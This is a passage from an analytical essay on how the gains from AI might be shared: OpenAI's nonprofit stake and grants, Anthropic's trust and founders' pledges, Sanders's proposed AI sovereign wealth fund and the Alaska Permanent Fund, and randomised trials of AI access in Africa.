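OpenAI's defence is that the nonprofit's shares have value now, while the old claim might never have paid anything. Taylor, who chairs both boards, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is what the first section calls an advance transfer. The Foundation can also sell some shares to pay for work on AI risks that would come too late if it had to wait for investors to reach their caps.

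OpenAI also says it needed the change to raise capital, and decent evidence supports that. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. If OpenAI had run short of money and ended up worth $200 billion, a claim on profits above the caps would have been worth nothing, and the nonprofit's 2 percent would have been worth $4 billion.

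The critics answer that the nonprofit got too little for giving up its claim on future profits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that it held the bulk of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and exchanged them for about a quarter of the company. Whether it held the bulk depends on the undisclosed caps. It clearly did if C was $300 billion, but if C was $3 trillion, its interests would have paid out mainly if OpenAI became extremely successful.

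But even a small chance of such a success matters a lot. Suppose C is $3 trillion and the company will be worth either $1 trillion or $10 trillion. The old claim is then worth more on average if the chance of $10 trillion is above about 3 percent. Even if restructuring doubled the company's value from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have been better off with the old claim on the smaller company ($2 trillion against $1.6 trillion). Investors who valued OpenAI at $730 billion presumably thought its chance of enormous success was higher than 1 percent.

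The nonprofit probably gave up a larger expected sum for a safer one. A charity can reasonably do that, but the case for it would be more convincing if the people who agreed to the terms had not also been running the company. California handled earlier conversions differently. When nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, their charitable assets went to separate foundations, such as the California Endowment, each with its own board. With an independent board, OpenAI's nonprofit could have hired its own bankers, asked for a higher price and published the terms.

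OpenAI's history is discouraging for anyone relying on a company's structure to guarantee a sharing promise. The company promised to give away its excess profits when they seemed remote, then withdrew the promise when they began to look possible and investors wanted them. The nonprofit ended up with $130 billion instead of $30 billion largely because two outside officials had the power to object, although a rival's bid and a public campaign helped to some extent.

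### What the Foundation has given away

A share of OpenAI does the public no good until the Foundation spends it. Its spending so far looks like this:

| Date | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.5 million in grants |
| 2025 | About $41 million in grants, to over 200 organisations |
| October 2025 | A commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, with no dates |
| March 2026 | A plan to invest at least $1 billion over the following year |
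| December 2026 | $1 billion of grants approved in eight months, of which it had paid several hundred million |

The 2025 figure comes from the Foundation's tax filing, which The New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. The filing valued the Foundation's stake at $167 billion at the end of 2025, so the Foundation gave away about one dollar for every 4,000 it held. This is weak evidence of its intentions, because it started the year with only $14 million on hand and most of the first two months after the restructuring fell in the holidays. The figures for December 2026 are from TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology news site.

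An ordinary private foundation in the United States must pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year. On assets of $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity despite its name, so the rule doesn't apply, and neither attorney general imposed a payout requirement in its place. At $1 billion a year, the foundation would take 25 years to fulfil its $25 billion commitment.

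The growth since 2025 is real, and the plan that *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) set out in March seems to be on schedule. In August the Foundation was still looking for someone to run its grant operations, according to its recruitment notice, *Come build the OpenAI Foundation*. A new organisation that tried to spend $8 billion in its first year would probably waste a lot of it. The Foundation's shares in OpenAI are also harder to sell while the company is private. A stock market listing would remove much of that difficulty, and $8 billion is only about 1 percent of the company's value.

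Waiting could let the foundation give more later if its shares keep rising. But a foundation that holds a single stock could lose most of its money in a crash, so EyesOnOpenAI wants it to diversify. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk and still makes large, predictable grants every year. The foundation's board is fully independent, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

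Much of the early money has stayed in the United States. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 nonprofits, based in 35 states and Washington, D.C., that will share $50 million. The Foundation's disease research could eventually help people anywhere, and its website features a project on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers. But the agreements don't specify how much of the money should go to other countries, although the mission is to benefit all of humanity.

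### Anthropic's trust and its founders' pledges

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its unusual feature is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board.

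The trust has no claim on Anthropic's profits. A board chosen by the trustees could give money away, within the limits of directors' duties to shareholders, but it is not obliged to. The trust is therefore a weaker sharing promise than the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI. It may still be a stronger check on the company, because the trustees are separate from Anthropic's board and gain nothing from a higher share price, while most of the Foundation's directors have also been directors of OpenAI.

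A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe in case the arrangement turns out badly. It's a sensible precaution for an untested design, but it also means the trustees could lose their power in a serious conflict over money, when nearly all the shareholders might oppose them. OpenAI's Foundation is better protected on this point, since the company can't alter the Foundation's special stock without the Foundation's approval.

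Nobody outside Anthropic can do much about a breach of its trust. By Anthropic's account, the company and certain long-standing groups of shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. The trust exists for a purpose and has no named beneficiaries. Because it isn't a charity like OpenAI's nonprofit, attorneys general also have a much less obvious basis for intervening.

The founders' pledges come closer to sharing the gains. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. He added that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had committed to matching them.

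These sums could be large. Anthropic's latest fundraising before it filed for a listing valued it at $965 billion, according to *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*. Assuming for illustration that each of the seven founders owned 2 percent, 80 percent of their shares would be worth about $108 billion, or 11 percent of the company. That is half the proportion of OpenAI that the OpenAI Foundation holds, and the founders had no obligation to promise any of it.

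The founders do not appear to have published a contract that makes the pledge binding. The pledge has no date and names no recipient, so no charity could take a founder to court for failing to pay. Each founder also decides what counts as a good cause. A founder could make the pledge enforceable by signing a contract with a particular charity, much as a firm would sign with the Windfall Clause's distributor. An employee who has already transferred shares to a charitable fund, however, can't take them back, because the gift is complete.

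Reputation may enforce this promise better than it enforces promises by companies. Seven named people have publicly pledged a simple percentage of their wealth, and journalists will be able to estimate what each of them owns. But wealth of this kind is new to them, and they may come to disagree about when to give. A founder who plans to donate everything at age 80 would not break the pledge by waiting until then.

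### What a stock market listing would change

Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI announced its own filing about a week later. A listing would make it much easier for shareholders to enforce the public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over the balance between profit and purpose if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's valuation, the threshold would fall from $19 billion to $2 million. A few charities could together buy enough stock to bring a case.

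They might not win it. The law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, and a vague purpose gives them wide discretion. Most of the new shareholders will also have bought the stock to make money, and they could use the same right to complain that the board is giving too much away.

A listing should also reveal some of the missing terms. A prospectus must describe who owns a company and how its special classes of stock work, so investors would expect to see the size of OpenAI's warrant and the vote needed to override Anthropic's trust. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI has asked the American securities regulator to delay OpenAI's listing until the company fully discloses the risks of its structure. The coalition says it is concerned for investors, but the public would also learn from the prospectus what it has been promised.

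For Anthropic's founders, the main change is that they will be able to sell their shares. Until now, a founder who had given nothing could say that the shares were hard to sell. That explanation will no longer work after a listing and the few months during which insiders usually agree not to sell. The founders could make the pledge binding at any point by moving 80 percent of their shares into an irrevocable charitable trust. If the trust's terms allowed it, they could keep their votes on those shares, and so their influence over the company.

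## Public ownership stakes in AI companies

If the public owned shares in an AI company today, it would gain from the company's success without collecting a payment out of later profits. This is an advance transfer, like the shares that went to OpenAI's nonprofit, except that the owner would be a government or its citizens. In 2026 OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump all spoke in favour of some version of this idea. The amounts ranged from a donation of perhaps 1 percent of a company's stock to a compulsory transfer of half.

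### The 2026 proposals

OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy document. The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth, and it could pay returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which introduces the document, calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". A critic at Tech Policy Press called the fund's mechanisms vague.

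In June, Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies would donate the shares, and that industry sources expected a stake of 1 to 5 percent. In early July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI wanted each of the big American developers, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, to put 5 percent into a fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund. Tom's Hardware reported that none of the other companies had indicated they would take part. If OpenAI's offer depends on the others joining, OpenAI doesn't have to contribute anything until they do.

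Trump told reporters on 5 June that a public stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). Five days later he said that the public would become "very rich" (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*, 2026). He gave no percentage and didn't say who would hold the shares. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that no details of his discussions with the industry were public as of July.

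Sanders has published the only full legal text, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It would tax any company with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI models, AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, or advanced robots. The company would pay once, in enough newly issued shares to give the government half ownership. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose people to sit on the company's board.

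Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Anthropic's position is more cautious than Sanders suggests. His bill lists the company among the supporters of an AI wealth fund, citing its post *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025). But the post collects other people's ideas and states that they don't necessarily represent Anthropic's views. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) mentions sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing only as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment. The company has also said it is exploring a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on the AI sector rather than by stock (Miami Herald). In July, Anthropic and the Trump administration denied discussing a government stake in the company (The Next Web, *Anthropic and the Trump administration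 deny discussing a government stake*).

### What a stake would pay

A fund that wants to last can pay out perhaps 4 percent of its value each year. The United States has about 270 million adults, so a stake in one company would pay each of them roughly this much:

| Value of the company | Public stake | Value of the stake | Payout per year | Per US adult per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 5% | $50 billion | $2 billion | $7 |
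| $1 trillion | 50% | $500 billion | $20 billion | $74 |
| $10 trillion | 5% | $500 billion | $20 billion | $74 |
| $10 trillion | 50% | $5 trillion | $200 billion | $740 |

A 5 percent stake would pay far too little to make people "very rich," in Trump's words. Latitude Media values OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. At those valuations, 5 percent of both companies would pay each adult about $13 a year. Even if adding Google and Meta brought the total to a hypothetical $8 trillion, the payment would be about $59 a year.

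Sanders promises much larger sums. His press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says that a 5 percent payout could give everyone in America, including children, more than $1,000 a year. That is correct for a fund of this size, since $350 billion shared among about 342 million people comes to $1,023 each. But half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic are worth only about $900 billion in total, so almost seven-eighths of the fund would have to come from other companies, presumably chipmakers and the owners of large data centres. At the same payout rate, a bill that took half of only OpenAI and Anthropic would pay about $130 per person a year.

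Shares also don't produce cash unless the company pays dividends or the owner sells them. Fortune points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, are not profitable. When asked what would happen if they stayed that way, Sanders answered, "We will see what happens", and added that the public couldn't lose money on stock it had received for free. That is true, but it doesn't explain where the $1,000 would come from. If the companies paid dividends worth 1 percent of their share price, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $205 per person.

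The commission could sell shares to make up the difference, although under the bill no payout can require a sale. If it sold 5 percent of its remaining shares every year, the public would lose half its shares and half its votes in about fourteen years. Sanders wants the fund to provide both an income and control over the companies, but until the companies pay large dividends, raising the income will mean giving up some control.

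### Keeping half of the company

Dilution threatens a public stake as much as it threatens the OpenAI Foundation's. If a company issued 5 percent more stock to its staff every year, a 5 percent public stake would shrink to about 3 percent in ten years. New shares sold at a fair price bring money into the company, so dilution isn't always a loss. But insiders could also issue themselves shares cheaply.

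Sanders's bill deals with this by also taxing every later issue of shares. For each new share a company sells or gives to an employee, it would have to give another to the government. Buying back shares wouldn't reduce what the company owes. American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, notes that these rules would override company bylaws and the board or shareholder votes normally held before issuing stock.

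The rule protects the public's percentage at the expense of the earlier private shareholders. Suppose the government owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company needs to raise $10 billion. New investors will insist on shares worth the full $10 billion. The company is then worth $110 billion, and the government's half has risen from $50 billion to $55 billion without the government paying anything. That $5 billion comes from the earlier private shareholders, whose holding falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. The company would therefore rather borrow than issue shares, and if it can't borrow, it may raise less and grow more slowly. A milder rule would let the fund keep its percentage by buying part of each new issue at the price other investors pay, but the fund would then need its own cash.

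The government's voting power needs separate protection, because many technology companies give their founders shares with extra votes. If a company had 90 ordinary shares and 10 founder shares with ten votes each, a government that received 100 new ordinary shares would own half of the company but have only 34 percent of the votes. The bill avoids this by requiring the company to hand over each class of stock in proportion, so the government would get 90 ordinary shares and 10 founder shares. Read literally, the bill would also give the government half of the special stock that OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust use to choose directors. Nobody has published comparable terms for OpenAI's 5 percent.

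Profits can also leave a company through its contracts. The bill would make large technology companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days, and the government would take half of the AI business only. At first, the same investors would own all of the old company and half of the new one. Every dollar of profit moved from the AI business to the old company would be worth 50 cents more to them, and they could move it by having the AI business sell its services to the old company too cheaply. The bill bans shared directors, loans and joint ventures between the two, which would help. But it doesn't regulate the prices they charge each other, so the government's representatives on the board would have to watch for bad deals.

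The bill gives small companies a reason to stay small. A company with AI sales of $199 million owes nothing, while one with $201 million owes half its stock. A startup near the threshold might well turn customers away or sell itself to a foreign buyer. The Windfall Clause avoids such a jump by raising its rates in brackets. Sanders's bill could similarly take 1 percent of a company's stock at $200 million in sales and more as the company grows.

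Enforcement against the companies themselves looks fairly strong. A company that hands over too few shares faces a penalty calculated at 60 percent instead of 50. This penalty grows with the company's value, which the first section's example showed is necessary. The fine for not filing a tax return is only $1 million, but tax officials can count a company's shares much more easily than they can check its profits. If a company moved abroad but the same shareholders still owned more than half of it, the bill would in most cases still treat it as American.

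### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Once the government holds the shares, the promise becomes the government's, and the public has to rely on later politicians to pay out the money. In Alaska, for example, voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The constitution lets the state invest the principal but not spend it. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend, under a law that set the total at roughly half of the fund's average earnings over five years.

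Alaska paid its dividend reliably until the state needed the money. Oil prices collapsed after 2014 and left a deficit of several billion dollars. In 2016 the legislature approved the full dividend of about $2,050 per person, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and residents received $1,022. He argued that otherwise the state would use up its savings and dividends would end altogether.

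State Senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the dividend law already committed the money and left the governor nothing to veto. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State*. The constitution forbids the state to dedicate revenue to a particular purpose, and the court found that the 1976 amendment exempted deposits into the fund but not dividend payments. Like other state spending, the dividend needs the legislature's approval every year, and the governor can veto it. Eligible residents therefore have no right to the amount set by the formula.

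Alaska did not follow the formula in any year from 2016 to 2025. Sanders's bill lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, when the formula would have paid well over $3,000. A 2018 law limits how much the state can take from the fund each year, but it lets politicians divide that amount between dividends and public services, which now get most of it.

This happened even though the dividend is very popular. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. Mike Dunleavy won the governor's office in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, but the legislature refused. The state has broken its promise only on the size of the dividend, which the constitution allowed it to reduce. Alaskans have still received a payment every year, and the principal has kept growing.

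The federal bill gives the public less protection than Alaska's residents have. According to Sanders's press release, the law would "guarantee" that AI's gains improve everyone's lives. But the bill only authorises Congress to spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value each year, so Congress would have to vote for the money and could spend it on health care or housing instead of payments to individuals. No constitutional amendment would protect the principal, so a later Congress could repeal the law with an ordinary majority and a president's signature, sell the shares and use the money to cut taxes.

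The fund would also hold much less per resident than Alaska's. Alaska's fund had over $89 billion in 2025, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, or about $120,000 per resident. A federal fund of $7 trillion would have about $20,000 per resident. Alaska can therefore pay a $1,000 dividend from less than 1 percent of its fund, whereas Sanders's fund would need to pay out 5 percent. Alaska's fund also holds many kinds of investments around the world. A fund invested only in AI would lose heavily in a crash, and its payout would fall too, because the bill bases each year's payout only on that year's average value. Supporters could fairly answer that the fund is meant to pay the most if AI takes over people's jobs, and that a diversified fund would do this less well.

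Putting shares into people's own accounts would be a stronger safeguard. To take the money back, a later government would have to confiscate it from millions of named owners instead of cutting one line in a budget. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that OpenAI's plan could use Trump accounts, savings accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Anthropic favours expanding such accounts, which can currently hold only index funds. The accounts would start small, since 5 percent of a $1 trillion company is worth about $185 per adult. Unless the rules prevented it, many people would probably sell, and poorer people would have the most reason to sell early.

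### Is the government a suitable shareholder?

A government that owns stakes in the AI companies it regulates has a reason to regulate them leniently. Tad DeHaven, of the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that the government buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, and argues that it can't stay neutral once it owns part of them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to want that company to grow.

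The government already has a similar financial interest in AI companies, however, because it takes 21 percent of their profits in tax. A 5 percent stake would increase that interest by perhaps a quarter. The stake would probably have a disproportionate effect on politicians, because a share price falls on the day a regulator announces a strict rule, while lost tax revenue appears years later and nobody can trace it to one decision. Politicians would face even more pressure to avoid strict rules if every voter had a personal account of AI shares.

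Sanders replies that ownership would let the public control the companies directly. His commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and environmental sustainability as well as financial solvency. Its representatives on company boards could pursue those goals even when that reduced profits, and nobody could sue them for it. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block most decisions but would need support from some private shareholders to pass anything.

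This answers the worry that the commission would care only about money, but it gives seven people a great deal of power. The press release says Congress would supply "a list of bipartisan names". Under the bill, the Senate majority leader draws up the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House for the other three. The minority party is consulted on five of the seven seats, and no more than four commissioners can belong to one party. A party that held both chambers and the presidency could probably choose a majority of the commissioners, who would vote half the stock of every large AI company in the country. The bill does forbid the commission to coordinate competing companies.

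The government could instead hold a passive stake, as it does in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government converted grants into about 10 percent of the company, an investment of $8.9 billion according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). It did the reverse with US Steel, where it received a "golden share" with special governance rights. A passive stake avoids government control of AI, but leaves the financial incentive that worries DeHaven and gives up the votes that could protect the stake from unfair deals.

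### What the companies may get in return

OpenAI's 5 percent offer became public while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. The Next Web interprets the offer as a hedge against Sanders's 50 percent proposal. Ethan Zuckerman suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation (Zuckerman, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026). But Fortune reports that Sam Altman first raised the idea with Trump in early 2025, so OpenAI can't have come up with it in response to these events.

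The donation could make financial sense. Giving away 5 percent of OpenAI would cost its other shareholders about $43 billion at the valuation from its March funding round. They would come out ahead if better treatment from the government raised the company's value by more than 5.3 percent, and a few months' head start with a leading model might do that. But the company would face its own commitment problem, because the government could still regulate as strictly as before once it had the shares. A compulsory transfer avoids this kind of bargain, since the company can't offer the shares in exchange for better treatment.

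Forcing companies to hand over a stake raises a legal problem that a voluntary gift avoids. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation, and the Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill's constitutionality. Sanders calls the transfer an excise tax, which Congress has wide power to impose, but a court may doubt that taking half of a company counts as a tax. DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the state already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource too, because developers trained it on everyone's books, songs, code and conversations. This is a decent argument for some payment by companies that train models, but not for setting the public's share at half or charging the same rate to companies that make robots or cooling equipment.

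Sanders's argument for the fund also supports paying people outside the United States. The bill says that AI draws its value from "humanity's collective intelligence" and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but all the payments would go to people in the United States, about 4 percent of the world's population. Many of the writers whose books were used to train the models live elsewhere. If the fund split its $350 billion a year among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43, which would mean far more to a poor family in Malawi than to most Americans.

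The practical defence is that Congress answers to American voters, who are unlikely to support a plan that sends 96 percent of the money abroad. Anthropic says it focused its framework on the United States because it is an American company, and that the principles are meant to be global. Other governments can buy shares for their citizens, and in 2026 the United Kingdom launched a £500 million fund to invest in British AI startups. But these governments would have to pay the market price for what Americans would receive free, and the poorest countries can least afford it.

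## Sharing access to AI compared with sharing its gains

The poorest countries can't afford to buy many shares in AI companies, but the companies could let people there use AI free or cheaply, which is called access sharing. Outcome sharing means making sure people end up better off, through money, services or measured results, whether or not they use AI themselves.

A developer can keep its promise to give people access to AI while those people become worse off. A call-centre worker who loses her job to a chatbot may be able to use the same chatbot free at home. COVAX had a similar gap between doses delivered and people vaccinated. People can also benefit from AI without using it themselves. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes how Kenya's courts used AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, which helped reduce a large backlog. People waiting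 for their cases to be resolved benefited even if they had never used a chatbot. A cash dividend from AI profits could reach a farmer who has no electricity.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and that an opportunity to benefit is not enough. They begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations while mothers and babies died. In 1959 Volvo let other carmakers use its new seat belt without paying royalties, and the design spread quickly around the world.

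Access provided most of the benefit in both cases, because a seat belt protects almost anyone who wears it. The value of a chatbot's advice depends much more on who asks for it and what they do next. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect that AI will need a mixture of open models, free services, public provision and international action, though they don't propose a detailed scheme.

They also give a reason to share technology instead of money. Foreign aid often comes with conditions and can distort the economies that receive it, while mobile phones have helped people in poor countries earn a living and get information without those problems. But money is more flexible and easier to value. Suppose a company gives a million people subscriptions that normally cost $240 a year and announces a gift of $240 million. If each subscription costs $24 to provide, the company has spent $24 million. If the recipients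 would have paid only $10 each, the gift is worth $10 million to them, and they would rather have had the $24 million in cash.

### Four kinds of access

| Form of access | Who can withdraw it | What it costs the giver | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free consumer use, such as a chatbot | The company, at any time | Computing for every question, and some lost subscriptions | A device, electricity, a connection, and a language the model handles well |
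| Subsidised programming interface (API), through which other software uses the model | The company, or whoever pays the subsidy | A discount on each request | The same, plus developers to build an application |
| Shared computing power | The cloud provider, at any time; donated chips are harder to take back | Scarce chips, or the cost of renting them | Engineers and data, plus a data centre for donated chips |
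| Open weights, meaning the model's parameters for anyone to download | Nobody, once people have copies | Lost sales, and control over misuse | Engineers, and hardware to run the model |

Free chatbots reach the most people, but they usually have usage limits. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues suggest charging less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do. But people in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price, and a developer that is already losing money may not want to cut prices.

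An API subsidy can target a particular use, such as a tool for nurses. The United States already helps to finance some purchases of American AI by other countries. Its Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million for this between January 2020 and September 2023, a tiny sum for a programme open to most of the developing world.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can weaken access without ending it. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an online essay on how the United States could use benefit sharing in diplomacy, lists the provider's options: offering a model one to three generations old, filtering its answers, slowing it down, limiting the number of copies, or cutting the user off. A promise of "access to advanced AI" would therefore need to specify which model, how much use and for how long. Otherwise a company could keep its promise by providing a slow, outdated model.

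Computing power is more flexible because the recipient can use it to train a model or run someone else's. But it's of little use to a country without engineers and data, and Dennis and colleagues note that most public computing schemes are in rich countries.

Open weights are the only form of access in the table that resembles an advance transfer, because the recipient keeps a working copy whatever happens to the company or its government. Developers in Latin America and Southeast Asia have built on open models to make Latam-GPT and SEA-LION, which handle their regions' languages better. But users still have to pay for the hardware, and the developer doesn't have to release its next model, so a country with a permanent copy of a 2024 model may find it obsolete by 2030. The World Bank finds that the proportion of notable new models with open weights has fallen steadily since 2020.

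### What people need first

A company could give everyone in Sub-Saharan Africa a free AI account and reach only a minority of them. In one study that Dennis and colleagues cite, 47 percent of the region's urban residents and 12 percent of its rural residents had internet access. Nearly a third of rural schools there lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. Nearly nine in ten 10-year-olds in the region can't read a simple text.

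Some of these obstacles are easier to get around than others. An AI service can reach people who can't read or can't afford a smartphone through voice calls on a basic phone. Poor fit with local conditions is harder to notice. The World Bank describes a medical AI tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned from what doctors do in high-income countries. A clinic that followed its advice would have spent money it needed for something else.

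### What the trials found

Researchers have tested whether access improves results by giving it to some people at random and comparing them with others.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues studied 640 small business owners in Kenya in a trial that ran from May to November 2023. Half could ask an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp, and the other half received standard business guides. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, 80 percent of the owners had never used generative AI before.

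On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did almost 10 percent worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. If a shop earning $100 a week loses 10 percent and one earning $300 gains 15 percent, their combined income rises by almost 9 percent, but the poorer shopkeeper earns $10 a week less.

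The weaker owners used the assistant about as often as the stronger ones, asked similar questions and got similar answers. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* explains that the weaker owners tended to pick generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which can easily lose money. The stronger owners chose ideas that suited their business. One planned for backup power during blackouts, and another added gaming accessories to a cybercafe. Equal access therefore probably widened the gap between the two groups.

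**Nigerian students.** De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*) ran a lottery for places in an after-school English programme in Benin City. Pairs of students, aged about 15 and from nine public schools, used Microsoft Copilot, which used GPT-4, for up to twelve 90-minute sessions in June and July 2024. Teachers started each session with a prepared prompt and kept the students on task. Power cuts and internet failures were common, but most sessions went ahead.

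Students who won a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also did better on their regular end-of-year exam, which covered much more than the programme had. De Simone and colleagues equate the overall gains with 1.5 to 2 years of schooling, a figure that is large partly because students learn so little in an ordinary year. The winners also got up to 18 extra hours of supervised English practice, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time rather than the chatbot.

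A larger trial with Sierra Leonean students avoided that problem by using AI during normal lessons. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes with 1,763 students to two groups. Half the classes were to use Gemini's tutoring feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks, and the others had their usual lessons. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro after that. Teachers in both groups received the same training.

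Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations in the classes with Gemini, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the exams. As in Nigeria, stronger students gained more. By the trial's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation below average would gain about 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 for a student who started equally far above average.

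Google and Fab AI had expected modest use, because only about 5 percent of people typically take up a new educational tool when it's voluntary. In this trial, 69 percent of students in the Gemini classes used the tool for the full 12 hours requested. The schools had devices, and teachers had planned lessons around Gemini. Google and Fab AI credit the teachers as much as the software. A free account without devices or planned lessons would probably have achieved much less.

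*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an assistant built on GPT-4o in 16 private clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly gave it to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who have three years' training and provide much of the country's primary care. The assistant read the officers' notes as they typed and suggested diagnoses and treatments. It cost about 4 cents per patient, or $40,000 per million patients.

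The officers with AI wrote better notes and were more likely to record a suitable treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent of the other officers' patients. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an effect of between 13 fewer failures and one more per thousand patients. The assistant may well have helped a little, but the trial was too small to show it. It could also pay for itself, since patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics.

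One reason for the small effect may be that officers often disregarded the assistant. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and rated 92 percent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed fewer than one in five. A company that measured only how many clinics used its model, or even the quality of their notes, would have reported success although patients may have benefited little.

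Weaker workers sometimes gain more from AI than stronger ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba identified customers' problems 4 to 11 percent faster when they had access to an AI assistant. Agents of middling ability improved most, and the weakest improved more than the best. Their task was much narrower than running a shop, which probably made it easier to use the AI's suggestions well. Faster service benefits the company and its customers, but it doesn't guarantee the agents higher pay.

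Some gains also disappear when the access does. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews trials, including one from 2023 with 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17. Those with OpenAI's Codex did far better during training, by 1.67 standard deviations, but no better on a test without it immediately afterwards. If a company withdrew its model from a school, students who had only learned to get code from it would lose what they had gained, though those who had learned English from it would keep their English.

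Newer models are much more capable than those in most of these trials, and they might give struggling shopkeepers better advice or do more of the work themselves. The problems with electricity, devices and trust would remain. The trials also cover only a few months, so none shows what happens to people's incomes over several years.

Trials of AI farming advice may provide better evidence on incomes. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that an AI chatbot from the nonprofit Digital Green had reached 460,000 farmers and advisers in five countries. This shows that access is wide, but not whether harvests have grown. Researchers plan to measure yields and household income in 600 Kenyan villages, according to the trial registration *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*. A similar trial in 317 Ethiopian villages will run until the end of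 2027.

### When governments restrict access

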